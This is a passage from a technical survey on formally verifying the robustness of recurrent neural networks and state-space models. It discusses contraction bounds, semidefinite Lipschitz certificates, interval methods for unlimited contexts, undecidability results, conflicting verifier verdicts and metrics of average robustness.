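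One property required the network to choose correctly whenever all the evidence pointed the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 ranges of evidence and allowed 100 minutes for each. The method settled 27 with invariants and 23 with the same polytopes but no invariants. In the other three cases, the number of faces reached about 100,000 within the first 15 steps. An exact star-set tool solved these three in about half a second each, because computing with stars doesn't require listing the faces. However, an invariant requires checking whether one star contains another, which means converting them back to polytopes.

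### Contraction

A verifier can also bound the distance between two runs of the network, one on the original sequence and one on an altered sequence. Write one step as h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t), and suppose that for all states and inputs

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖, with λ < 1

‖F(h, x) − F(h, x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The first inequality makes the network contracting, meaning that two different states move closer together when they receive the same input. In the second inequality, L is the input gain.

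Let d_t be the distance between the hidden states of the two runs after step t. To bound it, change the input first and the state second:

d_t ≤ ‖F(h, x) − F(h, x′)‖ + ‖F(h, x′) − F(h′, x′)‖ ≤ Lε + λd_{t−1}

where h and h′ are the two states after step t − 1. Both runs start from the same state, so d_1 ≤ Lε and d_2 ≤ (1 + λ)Lε. Continuing in this way gives

d_t ≤ (1 + λ + … + λ^(t−1))Lε ≤ Lε/(1 − λ)

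Liu and colleagues prove that this bound holds at every step of a sequence of any length, however the inputs vary from step to step. For a plain recurrent network with ReLU or tanh, whose slopes never exceed 1, λ can be the norm of W_hh and L the norm of W_hx. For the ℓ2 norm, these are the matrices' largest singular values. They need to be computed only once per network, and each sequence then requires only an ordinary forward pass.

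To certify the label with this bound, let w_l and w_j be the rows of output weights for the original label l and a rival label j. The difference between the two labels' scores can change by at most ‖w_l − w_j‖Lε/(1 − λ). If l's original lead over each rival is larger than the limit for that rival, the label cannot change.

Liu and colleagues instead compare the labels' probabilities, which softmax computes from the scores. They assume that with m labels, softmax shrinks differences by a factor of at least √m, which is false for more than four labels. When two labels each have a probability close to one half, raising one score by a small δ and lowering the other by δ changes each probability by about δ/2. The true factor is therefore 2 for any number of labels. Their formula gives 3.2 for ten labels, so their method could certify sequences that are not robust. Comparing the scores directly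 avoids this error.

The contraction bound works on the rotating two-neuron recurrence of Xie and Alanwar, where interval bounds fail. The contraction factor λ is about 0.85 and the input Lipschitz constant L is about 0.71, so the bound Lε/(1 − λ) is about 4.7ε. No wrapping occurs because rotating a vector doesn't change its ℓ2 norm.

In the running example the recurrent weight is 1, so λ is 1 and the method gives no bound. This is correct, because raising every input by 0.25 moves the state by 0.25t while the state stays positive. But the method can also give weak bounds for networks that are quite robust, because it assumes that the change at every step lies in the direction the weights stretch most and that no ReLU reduces it. A coordinate-wise limit on the inputs loosens the bound further. If each of 40 features can change by 0.01, the ℓ2 norm of the change at one step can reach 0.01√40,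 or about 0.063.

Contraction also conflicts with long memory. With λ = 0.9, the bound is 10Lε, but an input's effect almost disappears within 50 steps. With λ = 0.99, up to 61 percent of the effect can remain after 50 steps, but the bound rises to 100Lε.

### Lipschitz constants from semidefinite programs

The contraction argument takes the worst case at each step separately, and treating the steps together gives a tighter bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) computes a Lipschitz constant for the unrolled network, a bound on how much the network can amplify the difference between two inputs. Each input consists of the whole sequence and the initial hidden state. The constant holds for all pairs of inputs, so the user does not have to choose a sequence first.

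Their method, RNN-SDP, relies on the fact that the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1. Take one neuron, h = tanh(wx), and let the input change by Δx and the output by Δh. Since Δh lies between 0 and wΔx,

Δh(wΔx − Δh) ≥ 0

The goal is the smallest ρ for which Δh² ≤ ρΔx² always holds. Adding twice the expression above to Δh² − ρΔx² gives

Δh² − ρΔx² + 2Δh(wΔx − Δh) = (w² − ρ)Δx² − (Δh − wΔx)²

If ρ ≥ w², the right-hand side is never positive. The added term is never negative, so Δh² − ρΔx² cannot be positive either. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √ρ, which equals |w| when ρ = w².

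A full network has one such inequality for every neuron at every step. RNN-SDP gives each inequality its own multiplier and searches for the multipliers that allow the smallest ρ. This is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a certain matrix must have no positive eigenvalues. For m input features, n hidden neurons and N steps, the matrix has mN + n(N + 1) rows, so the computation grows with sequence length.

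Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested the method on 100 networks trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. They trained each network until the norm of W_hh was below 1, so every network was contracting. For sequences of 1 to 100 steps, they compared the certified constant with the largest amplification that gradient ascent found. The certified value was less than 1 percent higher for one step and about 30 percent higher for long sequences. Since the true constant lies between the two numbers, the bounds were fairly tight. Ten million random input pairs gave much lower estimates than gradient ascent, and the gap widened with sequence length.

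The certified constant was highest for the shortest sequences and levelled off after about ten steps. Short sequences are more sensitive because an error in the initial hidden state has had little time to fade. Hamelbeck and Schiffer point out that earlier Lipschitz methods assume a fixed initial state. This matters in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly restarts the network to predict the next few seconds, so the effect of a wrong initial state never has time to disappear. The definition of robustness that most verifiers use also ignores this error, because it starts every altered sequence from the same hidden state.

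Restricting the inputs to between −1 and 1 lowered the certified constants by only 1.1 percent on average. Tanh is steepest near zero, so the restricted range still includes the most sensitive inputs.

Even when the Lipschitz constant levels off, the bound it gives on the effect of an ε-bounded attack grows with sequence length. The constant limits the output change relative to the ℓ2 norm of the change to the whole sequence, which can reach ε√T over T steps. For the neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.5, the exact constant for long sequences is about 1.15. With ε = 0.1, this bounds the output change by about 1.15 for 100 steps and 11.5 for 10,000. The contraction bound is 0.2 for any length, which is also the true maximum. RNN-SDP is better suited to short sequences, uncertain initial states and perturbations with a total budget.

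### Unlimited contexts

Language models often read a document after a long stretch of other text, its context. Xie and Alanwar ask whether intervals can cover contexts of any length. In the layers that suit intervals best, each coordinate of the hidden state has the form

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + u_t, with 0 ≤ a_t < 1

and the network computes a_t and u_t from the inputs alone. Mamba has this form, and so does minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gate does not read the hidden state. Such a recurrence is diagonal and nonnegative, so raising h_{t−1} never lowers h_t. The largest state at one step comes from the largest at the previous step, and the smallest from the smallest. If the verifier knows the exact ranges of a_t and u_t and treats them as independent, following these two ends gives the exact range of h_t, no matter how many steps have passed.

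Intervals lose precision only when those ranges are computed. In a minGRU, a_t = 1 − g_t and u_t = g_t v_t, where g_t is the gate and v_t the new value. Suppose v_t is always 2 and g_t can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The true state rises from 0 towards 2 and never passes it. A verifier that stores separate ranges has a_t in [0.4, 0.6] and u_t in [0.8, 1.2], and its interval for the state approaches [1.33, 3]. This interval is too wide because the verifier treats a_t and u_t as independent, although both depend on g_t. The excess width stays bounded as the sequence gets longer.

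In experiments with ten trained models of this kind, Xie and Alanwar divided the margin that intervals lost by the loss expected from the network's local sensitivity. Lengthening the context from 256 to 4,096 tokens changed this ratio by a factor between 0.69 and 1.06, which confirms that the loss does not build up. However, the intervals were very loose at every length, with ratios between 508 and 178,000.

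In two trained models whose layers rotate their state, however, the median ratio for interval boxes was about 5 × 10^65 even with no added context. When Xie and Alanwar replaced each box with a disk, the ratio stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 for every context length, including the infinite limit. They prove that a disk's radius is at most π/2 times the radius of the smallest disk with the same centre that contains the reachable states. This bound requires known rotation angles. If the input influences the angle, no constant factor covers all cases.

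Intervals can also fail on an LSTM in which the effects of perturbations fade over time. Xie and Alanwar construct one with two hidden units and constant gates, driven by inputs between −ε and ε. Its true states stay within a region whose size is proportional to ε, but for any ε above zero, its interval box eventually becomes at least 0.94 wide. As in the rotating recurrence, the recurrent matrix has both positive and negative entries, and interval arithmetic ignores their signs. Reducing ε only delays the failure, by roughly the same number of steps for each tenfold reduction.

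Trained LSTMs and GRUs showed the same pattern. When only one token could change, the largest change that intervals could certify (the certified radius) fell to less than about a ten-thousandth of its initial value within 16 steps. Intervals certified nothing when the altered token was 128 or more steps from the end. On most documents, zonotopes with 2,048 shared coefficients kept at least a tenth of the initial radius for up to 128 steps in the GRU and 512 in the LSTM.

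### One proof for every number of repetitions

For the nonnegative diagonal layers, Xie and Alanwar derive certificates for a context that repeats the same stretch of text any number of times. An attacker can alter each copy differently within the perturbation sets. The simplest case is a single repeated token. Write the range of a_t as a centre a_c plus or minus a radius a_r, with upper end a_hi, and the range of u_t as u_c plus or minus u_r. The interval for the state then approaches one with centre and radius

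c* = u_c/(1 − a_c), r* = (a_r|c*| + u_r)/(1 − a_hi)

In the minGRU example, c* is 1/0.5 = 2 and r* is (0.1 × 2 + 0.2)/0.4 = 1, so the interval is [1, 3]. This is slightly wider than [1.33, 3], the best interval for these ranges, because the formula handles centres and radii separately. Once the state is in [1, 3], no permitted input can move it out, so the interval is an invariant.

This interval covers only the limit of infinitely many copies. After one token, the state in the example can be 0.8, which lies outside [1, 3]. To cover every number of copies, including none, Xie and Alanwar use the fact that the centre always stays between its starting value of 0 and c*. In the example, the radius never exceeds 1, so the state always lies in [−1, 3]. For longer passages, the verifier combines all the steps of one copy into a single update and finds its fixed point. In a network with several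 layers, the intervals from one layer become the repeating inputs of the next. In total, the verifier makes a fixed number of passes over one copy of the context and one pass over the document.

Certifying every number of copies was much harder than certifying the infinite limit. On models without robust training, with a perturbation of only 10^−8, the certificate for every number of copies covered at most 0.5 percent of documents, while the infinite-limit certificate covered between 84 and 93.5 percent.

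### Training for the certificate

Robust training can lower these bounds by adding the verifier's loss to the training objective, but how well this works depends on how much context the loss covers. In Mamba and minGRU, a coordinate that forgets slowly also takes in new information slowly. With a constant gate of 0.0001, a minGRU coordinate reaches only 5 percent of its final level after 512 tokens. A loss computed on 512-token documents therefore includes little of the uncertainty that coordinate would accumulate over an infinite context. Training can reduce the loss by slowing coordinates down without making the network more robust over long contexts. In a first study of film reviews with synonym substitution, Mamba and minGRU models lost their infinite-context certificates, and Xie and Alanwar traced most of the failures to overly wide intervals in these slow coordinates.

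A second study added the bound for every number of copies to the loss from the beginning of training and limited each coordinate's memory to about 512 tokens. The minGRU models reached 83.7 percent accuracy on unaltered reviews and had certificates for every number of copies on 72.2 percent of documents, only 2.8 points fewer than with no context. The new loss also worked without the memory limit.

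Mamba's results were worse. It kept 99 percent of its certificates when the context could contain any number of copies, but its accuracy fell by an average of 9.9 points, and two of the three training runs ended below 78 percent accuracy. Some of the memory-limited models' success also came from forgetting the document, since they retained no detectable information about it when 4,096 neutral tokens followed. On a separate task that required memory, only a limit of 2,048 tokens, twice the span the task needed, preserved both the certificates and most of the memory.

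Certificates for arbitrary contexts remain weak. Xie and Alanwar cover every sequence over a chosen set of tokens by enclosing the set in one box. This certified 85.5 percent of documents for Mamba and 75.7 percent for minGRU when the set was a single neutral token, repeated any number of times, but no documents when the set had 8 or 64 tokens. All the models had two layers of width 64 and no pretraining, so the results provide little evidence about large language models.

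### Which bound suits which network

Three small recurrences show how much the choice of method matters. The third is Xie and Alanwar's rotating pair, whose two coordinates have different true ranges.

| Recurrence | Inputs | True range at step 100 | Linear invariant | Contraction | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(h + x) | [−3, 3] | [0, 300] | [0, 300] | no bound | no bound |
| ReLU(0.5h + x) | [0.9, 1.1] | [1.8, 2.2] | [1.8, 55.6] | [1.8, 2.2] | [1.8, 2.2] |
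| Rotating pair | [−ε, ε] | ±3.03ε and ±2.68ε | no bound | within 4.7ε of zero | no bound |

A linear invariant suits a network that keeps adding up its inputs. It has no solution for the rotating pair, because one step turns bounds of ±α(t − 1) into ±(1.2α(t − 1) + 0.5ε), which is wider than ±αt from step 6 on for any slope α. Contraction handles rotation but requires the effect of earlier states to fade. A fixed interval also requires this, and the effect must still fade when interval arithmetic replaces the weights with their absolute values. However, a fixed interval can adapt to the inputs, whereas the contraction bound uses the same λ and L for every sequence.

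Contraction is the easiest method to apply to an ordinary recording because it allows the inputs to vary from step to step. The invariants require one description that covers all the inputs, and the certificates for repeated contexts apply only when the text repeats. For a plain recurrent network, it is therefore sensible to check the norm of W_hh first. If it is well below 1, one short calculation may prove robustness at every sequence length.

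### What no algorithm can decide

All of these methods can fail to prove a true property. For sequences of unlimited length, no sound method can avoid this on every network, because Bollig's undecidability result rules out an algorithm that always reaches the right answer. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that it is also undecidable whether a state-space model accepts at least one string of symbols, even when the model is diagonal.

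The proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Minsky machine ever reaches its final state. Alsmann and Lange build a three-layer model that reads a string describing a supposed run of the machine. The first layer keeps the two counters by adding 1 or −1 at each step. The second recovers the machine's previous state from the recurrence h_t = h_{t−1}/4 + x_t, which stores earlier symbols in successive digits, and checks whether each move is legal. The third adds up the errors. The model accepts only if there are no errors and the run ends in the final state, so deciding whether it accepts at least one string would decide whether the machine ever reaches that state. The counters have a recurrent coefficient of 1, so the model is not contracting.

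Limiting the length or the numerical precision makes the problem decidable:

| Restriction on a diagonal model | Complexity |
|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| At most n symbols, problem size counted as n | NP-complete |
| At most n symbols, n written in binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, at least 6 | PSPACE-complete |

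The last row applies to deployed models, which store every number in a fixed number of bits and so have only finitely many hidden states. If a long string brings the model back to an earlier combination of states, removing the symbols in between does not change the final answer. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if a model with k layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number accepts any string, it accepts one that is at most 2^(2kdb) symbols long. For one layer with 64 numbers of 16 bits each, this limit is 2^2048, a number with more than 600 digits.

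## Conflicting verdicts on the same networks and how to check a verdict

Two published analyses of the same small speaker-recognition network contradict each other. Jacoby and colleagues ran their invariant-based tool RnnVerify and the unrolling tool RNSVerify on 25 inputs at every horizon from 2 to 20, and both tools found the network robust on all 475 queries. Tran and colleagues later analysed the network with exact star sets, using the same inputs and the same perturbation limit of 0.01, and found counterexamples at each of the four horizons they report.

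| Horizon T | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 4 |
| 10 | 16 | 9 |
| 15 | 19 | 6 |
| 20 | 13 | 12 |

Tran and colleagues also reran RnnVerify with the limit raised from 0.01 to 1, and it still found the network robust at all 25 inputs. They reran RNSVerify too, but reported only its running times. Its verdicts would have been useful because RNSVerify and exact star sets are both complete methods, so they should agree when given the same network and the same question.

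The verdicts contradict each other only on the small network. On the six larger networks, Tran and colleagues used relaxed stars, which can return "unknown" but never "not robust".

### Possible explanations

RnnVerify's queries compare the top label only with the runner-up, while the star analysis compares it with all 19 rivals. The verdicts could both be right if every counterexample involves a label other than the runner-up. For input x1 at T = 20, label 10 can overtake label 1, so this explanation fails if label 10 was the runner-up on the unaltered sequence. The explanation also has to hold for all 31 refuted queries, and it fits poorly with the result at ε = 1. The runner-up would have to stay below the top label for all 25 inputs while each of the 40 features moves by up to 1 at every step.

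Ties between labels could also explain the conflict. Tran and colleagues describe 20 ReLU output neurons, whereas Jacoby and colleagues' equations apply no activation function to the output layer. If all 20 weighted sums are negative, ReLU turns every score into 0 and all labels tie. However, RnnVerify's query counts a tie with the runner-up as a violation, so RnnVerify should also have failed if it had applied the same ReLU. Ties can therefore explain the conflict only if one tool applied ReLU to the outputs and the other did not. The example at x1 doesn't look like an all-zero tie, because the plot of its output ranges has an axis from −3 to 3, and ReLU outputs cannot be negative.

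The tools may also have analysed different networks. RnnVerify reads TensorFlow files, and Tran and colleagues had to import the weights into NNV, which runs in MATLAB. A transposed matrix or a missing bias would change the network without causing an error. Tran and colleagues note that their exact and approximate results are consistent, but both methods would use the same imported weights, so this doesn't rule out a loading error.

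The most direct explanation for the result at ε = 1 would be a software error in RnnVerify, but that would not explain why RNSVerify, which works differently, gave the same answers. Their agreement would require a second error or a mistake in the queries that both tools received. For example, if the input constraints contradict each other, no sequence satisfies them, and a verifier will report "robust" for any ε. To test for this, one can remove the condition on the outputs and check that the query is satisfiable, which it must be because the unaltered sequence satisfies it. Such a mistake could not have affected every network, since RnnVerify failed to prove many queries on the larger ones.

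Finally, the star implementation may contain an error. Running its counterexamples through the original TensorFlow network would help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What the original network would show |
|---|---|
| Different questions | A label other than the runner-up overtakes the top label |
| ReLU on the outputs in one tool only | All 20 scores are negative, or all are 0 |
| Different weights | The scores differ from NNV's even on the unaltered sequence |
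| Error in RnnVerify or its queries | The runner-up reaches the top label's score |
| Error in the star implementation | Scores agree on the unaltered sequence, but no rival reaches the top label on the supposed counterexample |

Input x14 at T = 20 is a good place to start. The exact analysis produced a single star there, so every score is a linear function of the inputs. For each rival label, the rival's score minus the top label's score is therefore largest at a corner of the input set, which can be found from the signs of that difference's gradient. Running the network nineteen times, once at the corner for each rival, would show whether the counterexample exists.

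The result at ε = 1 can be tested without star sets. If an attack finds a sequence within that limit on which the runner-up label scores at least as high as the top label, RnnVerify's verdict is wrong. Even without an attack, the unaltered scores of two of the 25 random inputs may provide a counterexample if the inputs differ by at most 1 in every feature, because each then lies in the other's perturbation set.

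The two papers do not settle which verdicts are correct. The result at ε = 1 is evidence against RnnVerify, but RNSVerify's matching verdicts make a fault in RnnVerify alone less likely.

### Counting proofs over 2,850 queries

Tran and colleagues also reran RnnVerify on the six larger networks. Their individual counts add up to 1,918 proved queries out of 2,850, one fewer than in RnnVerify's own paper. They report a total of 2,191 because of an addition error. One gets that figure by counting the 337 proofs for N_{4,0} twice and leaving out the 64 for N_{8,0}. The same error explains their total of 1,241 for the four largest networks, where the correct sum is 968.

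The star method proved 2,463 queries without relaxation and 1,978 with full relaxation, respectively 28 percent and 3 percent more than the corrected total for RnnVerify. The published comparison understates the star method's results, giving a 12.5 percent gain and a 9.7 percent loss. The next table adds up the counts for five of the networks, each with 475 queries.

| Network | RnnVerify, rerun | Stars, no relaxation | Stars, full relaxation |
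|---|---|---|---|
| N_{2,0} | 475 | 459 | 448 |
| N_{4,0} | 337 | 466 | 444 |
| N_{4,2} | 330 | 374 | 304 |
| N_{4,4} | 237 | 462 | 298 |
| N_{8,0} | 64 | 364 | 206 |

On the sixth network, N_{2,2}, RnnVerify proved all 475 queries, including 25 at T = 20. Stars without relaxation proved 9 of those 25. If RnnVerify is sound, the runner-up cannot reach the top label's score on the other 16, and stars may have failed to prove them because another label can reach it or because the star bounds are too loose. If RnnVerify is unsound, even the runner-up may be able to reach that score on some of the 16.

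Proving more queries is an advantage only if the proofs are valid. A program that always answered "robust" would "prove" all 2,850 queries. The scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues describe for the verification competition discourage this by awarding 10 points for a correct verdict and deducting 150 for a wrong one. If all 12 counterexamples at T = 20 also violate RnnVerify's own queries, its 25 verdicts on the small network would score 13 × 10 − 12 × 150 = −1,670 points, compared with 0 for answering "unknown" every time.

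The counts are also harder to compare because the two methods check different properties. A valid star proof covers every rival class, so it also proves the narrower property that RnnVerify checks, but the reverse is not true.

### The speed comparison

Tran and colleagues say in their abstract that the approximate star method is 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier methods. The largest ratio in their tables is 4,981, for N_{4,0} at T = 19, where full relaxation took 0.05 seconds and RnnVerify took 271. RnnVerify was faster in other cases. For N_{4,4} at T = 20, stars without relaxation took 509 seconds and RnnVerify took 2.6, so the star method was about 195 times slower. It was 11 times slower for N_{2,2} at the same horizon.

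These times also include failed attempts. RnnVerify was fast on N_{4,4} partly because its failed attempts ended quickly. It proved only 8 of the 25 queries, while the slower star method proved 21. Both the time and the number of proofs change so much with the settings that a single speed ratio cannot describe the comparison.

The claim that exact stars are about ten times faster than RNSVerify should be easier to interpret because both methods are complete. But if their verdicts differ, at least one of them isn't solving the intended problem, and the speed ratio is weak evidence of their relative efficiency.

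### Replaying a counterexample

To check a "not robust" verdict, one confirms that the altered sequence stays within the permitted limit at every step, then runs it through the original network from the same initial hidden state. This check does not need the verifier's reported outputs. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues specified which version of the reference program recomputed the outputs.

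Small numerical differences still cause problems. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance, so two opposite verdicts could both be correct. Suppose a second output of at least 2.50005 is unsafe in the one-neuron network with ε = 0.25. The network is robust because its second output is at most 2.5. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the sequence (0.75, 1.75) would count as a counterexample because its output of 2.5 is only 0.00005 below the unsafe region.

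The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the inputs. If the recomputed output is inside the unsafe region, the counterexample shows that any tool that answered "robust" was wrong. If the output misses the region by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still receives full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that answered "robust". Results very close to the boundary can depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, so fixing the software version makes the decision repeatable but not exact.

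Several tools in the competition, including NNV, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN, support recurrent networks. But the published overview of the 2026 benchmarks lists no recurrent network, so the competition does not test this part of their code.

### Testing a "robust" verdict

An attack can show that a verifier was wrong to declare an input robust, but it cannot confirm that the verifier was right, so problems with known answers make better tests. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on their feed-forward networks with planted failures, and three of them produced false proofs of robustness. The tests also included ordinary inputs, so that developers could not assume that every correct answer was "not robust".

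α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "verified" all nine inputs with planted failures in one network when they split on activations. The cause was a library that both tools use to compute bounds. It assumed that a pooling layer, which averages small patches of an image, always moves by the width of one patch, and it gave wrong bounds when the patches overlapped. Agreement between the two tools was therefore no evidence that either was right. The developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

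The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which falsely verified all ten such inputs in a tanh network and 19 of 20 in two vision transformers. RnnVerify uses an earlier version of Marabou to check its invariants. But Marabou did not falsely verify any inputs in the fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. Those networks are closer to what RnnVerify passes to it, so these errors do not explain the conflict with star sets.

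The competition has since adopted the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance has a counterexample, and a "robust" answer probably indicates a bug in the verifier. Earning points is still not easy with this known in advance, because a tool has to produce a valid counterexample.

A recurrent verifier can be tested in the same way on networks small enough to solve by hand. If the one-neuron network receives 1 ± ε at each of five steps, its largest final output is 5 + 5ε. If outputs of 5.5 or more are unsafe, a sound verifier cannot return "robust" when ε is 0.1 or more. This query has a constant input and uses only one ReLU, so RnnVerify, RNSVerify and star sets could all attempt it.

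One can also check the bounds behind a verdict. If any permitted sequence gives a neuron a value outside the interval the verifier computed for it, the bound is wrong, even if the final verdict is correct. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, automatically compares sampled runs with its computed bounds. Xie and Alanwar tested their certificates on random points, random corners of the perturbation set and the corner identified by the gradient. No score left its computed range in 81,617 checks on a GRU and 84,983 on an LSTM.

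One could test RnnVerify's invariants by running the disputed counterexamples through the small network and comparing the hidden state at each step with the tool's linear bounds. If a state exceeds its bound, the supposed invariant is false. If every state stays within its bounds but the output is still unsafe, the error is in the final query.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also return a proof along with its verdict. In the one-neuron network with ε = 0.25, suppose second outputs of at least 2.6 are unsafe. A violation would have to satisfy

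x_1 ≤ 0.75, x_2 ≤ 1.75, x_1 + x_2 ≥ 2.6

Adding the first two inequalities gives x_1 + x_2 ≤ 2.5, which contradicts the third. For a larger linear program, the proof is a list of non-negative multipliers, one per inequality, that make the inequalities add up to a contradiction. The checker only has to multiply and add, and it can use exact fractions. When a ReLU is unstable, the proof has a separate list for each of the two cases. The checker also confirms that no case is missing.

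Such a checker can be much smaller than the verifier, so there is less code to trust. This is useful because verifiers are complicated, and AI now helps to write some of them. One of these, vibecheck, was created in two months with an AI coding agent and took second place in the 2026 competition.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers and cannot test most other verifiers. RnnVerify offers a partial substitute because the slopes of its invariants are a compact record of the argument. Another feed-forward verifier could repeat the queries that check those invariants.

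A proof checker can accept a correct proof about the wrong network if the verifier imported the wrong weights. The weights, the initial hidden state and the unsafe region still need to be compared separately with the original problem.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most real numbers only approximately. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it stores 1 + 10^(−17) as 1. If that sum is an upper bound on an output, a verifier could wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 1. Jacoby and colleagues found more serious numerical problems in RnnVerify, which in a few cases proved more queries at a longer horizon than at a shorter one. They traced this to instability in the mixed-integer solver or the feed-forward verifier.

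Outward rounding prevents ordinary rounding errors from making an interval too small. After each operation, the verifier moves the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Xie and Alanwar move the result of a basic operation outward by one representable number, and the result of a function such as tanh by four. For a sum of n products x_i y_i, they widen the result on each side by

(nu / (1 − nu)) Σ|x_i y_i|, where u = 2^(−53)

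and add a small term for numbers too close to zero to store normally. With 64 products, the factor in front of the sum is only about 7 × 10^(−15).

The four-step rule assumes that the computer's library functions are off by no more than twice the gap between neighbouring representable numbers. Xie and Alanwar measured errors of at most one gap in tests that included ten million random arguments per function, but they did not prove that larger errors are impossible. Under this assumption, they rechecked 208,020 certificates from their second training study, and all of them remained valid. PyRAT's developers also state that their verifier accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

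These certificates apply to the network computed in exact arithmetic, which may differ from the program a user runs. In one Mamba model, 11 percent of the first layer's forgetting factors became exactly 1 when stored in single precision, which keeps about seven digits. At those steps, the corresponding parts of the hidden state do not fade. A proof for contexts of unlimited length depends on these factors being below 1, so it does not automatically cover the single-precision program.

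Outward rounding can also make bounds too wide to be useful, because the added width passes through the recurrence. In the rotating two-neuron example, interval bounds grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, so a rounding allowance of 10^(−16) reaches 1 after about 200 steps, even when the input is unaltered. Xie and Alanwar had the same problem with their GRU and LSTM certificates, which had to account for about 1,460 unaltered positions. They did not recheck these certificates because outward rounding would have invalidated all of them. They suggest using contraction to bound the rounding error of the unaltered run instead.

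## Average robustness over a collection of test sequences

Since each verdict covers only one sequence, Tran and colleagues summarise a network by its average robustness over a collection of N sequences. Let r_j be 1 if the network is robust at sequence j and 0 if it is not. Then

A = (r_1 + … + r_N) / N

In their example, a network proved robust at 20 of 25 sequences has an average robustness of 20/25 = 0.8. This assumes that the network is not robust at the other five. If the verifier returned "unknown" for any of them, 0.8 is a lower bound.

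### What unknown verdicts do to the average

Suppose a sound verifier proves robustness at P of the N sequences, finds genuine counterexamples at Q and returns "unknown" at the rest. Then

P/N ≤ A ≤ 1 − Q/N

The width of this interval is the share of unknown verdicts. If three of the five remaining sequences in the example have counterexamples and two are unknown, A lies between 0.8 and 0.88. An attack can lower the upper end without a verifier. In Shi and colleagues' tests of a seven-step digit network on 100 images, 84 proofs and two successful attacks put the average between 0.84 and 0.98.

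Relaxed star sets never return "not robust", so they cannot lower the upper bound on average robustness. For the speaker-recognition network N_{8,0} at T = 20, Tran and colleagues proved robustness at 17 of 25 inputs without relaxation and at 9 with full relaxation. These results give lower bounds of 0.68 and 0.36 for the same network, inputs and perturbations, so the network's average robustness is at least 0.68 and could be 1.

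Lower bounds can also rank networks differently depending on the verifier's settings. At T = 20, the method without relaxation proved 21 inputs robust for N_{4,4} and 18 for N_{4,2}, but with full relaxation it proved 12 and 15. Neither result shows which network is more robust, because that would require one network's lower bound to exceed the other's upper bound, and therefore at least one counterexample for the less robust network.

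Each sequence needs only one proof, so proofs from several sound verifiers can be combined if they are all for the same property. RnnVerify's two proofs for N_{8,0} at T = 20 compare the top label only with the runner-up, so they don't count towards an average that involves all 19 other labels.

### Exact values for the small network

Verification with exact star sets leaves no unknown verdicts, so it gives the exact average. The next table uses Tran and colleagues' verdicts on the small speaker-recognition network. These verdicts conflict with RnnVerify's. The last column, calculated from Tran and colleagues' individual results, counts only inputs that were also robust at every shorter horizon in the table.

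| Horizon T | Robust inputs | Average robustness | Robust so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 of 25 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 16 of 25 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 19 of 25 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 13 of 25 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The average rises between 10 and 15 steps because three inputs, x2, x14 and x15, change from not robust to robust and none changes the other way. An input can become robust at a longer horizon because each query checks only the final step, with a new reference label for each horizon. Inputs x14 and x15 fail again at 20 steps.

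If the requirement covered every step, the average could never rise. The average in the last column never rises, but it covers only four of the 20 steps, so the share of inputs that keep their label at all 20 steps is at most 0.44.

### Measures that resemble it

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016) uses the complement of average robustness, "adversarial frequency", which is the probability that a randomly drawn input has a counterexample within ε. It also defines "adversarial severity" as the average distance to the nearest counterexample among those inputs, so a smaller number is worse. If ε is 0.1, failures at distances 0.09 and 0.001 count equally toward the frequency but contribute very different distances to the severity.

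Bastani and colleagues retrained an image classifier on counterexamples from one attack. The retrained classifier looked more robust when they measured it with the same attack, but not with a second one. An average that counts inputs as robust when an attack fails is only an upper bound on the true average, and training can lower the attack's success rate without making the network more robust.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines certified accuracy as the share of test examples at which the prediction is both correct and robust at a given radius. Average robustness does not require correctness, so a classifier that always gives the same label has an average robustness of 1, but its certified accuracy is only the share of examples with that label. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017)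 computed certified accuracy exactly for a feed-forward digit classifier. With ε = 0.1, they found counterexamples for 4.38 percent of the test images and proofs for all the others, so the certified accuracy was 95.62 percent.

The average certified radius removes the need to choose ε. For each input, the verifier finds the largest ε at which it can prove robustness, which *MACER* (2020) describes as a lower bound on the true robust radius. The measure is the mean of these radii, with *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) counting misclassified inputs as zero. *REaaS* (2023) proves that the mean equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. Two invented networks, each correct on four inputs, show what this area can conceal:

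| Network | Certified radii | Mean radius | Certified accuracy at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Second | 0.40, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.115 | 0.25 |

The second network's curve is at 1 up to ε = 0.02 and then at 0.25 up to ε = 0.40, so the area under it is 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.38 = 0.115, and the one very robust input contributes more of that area than the three fragile ones combined.

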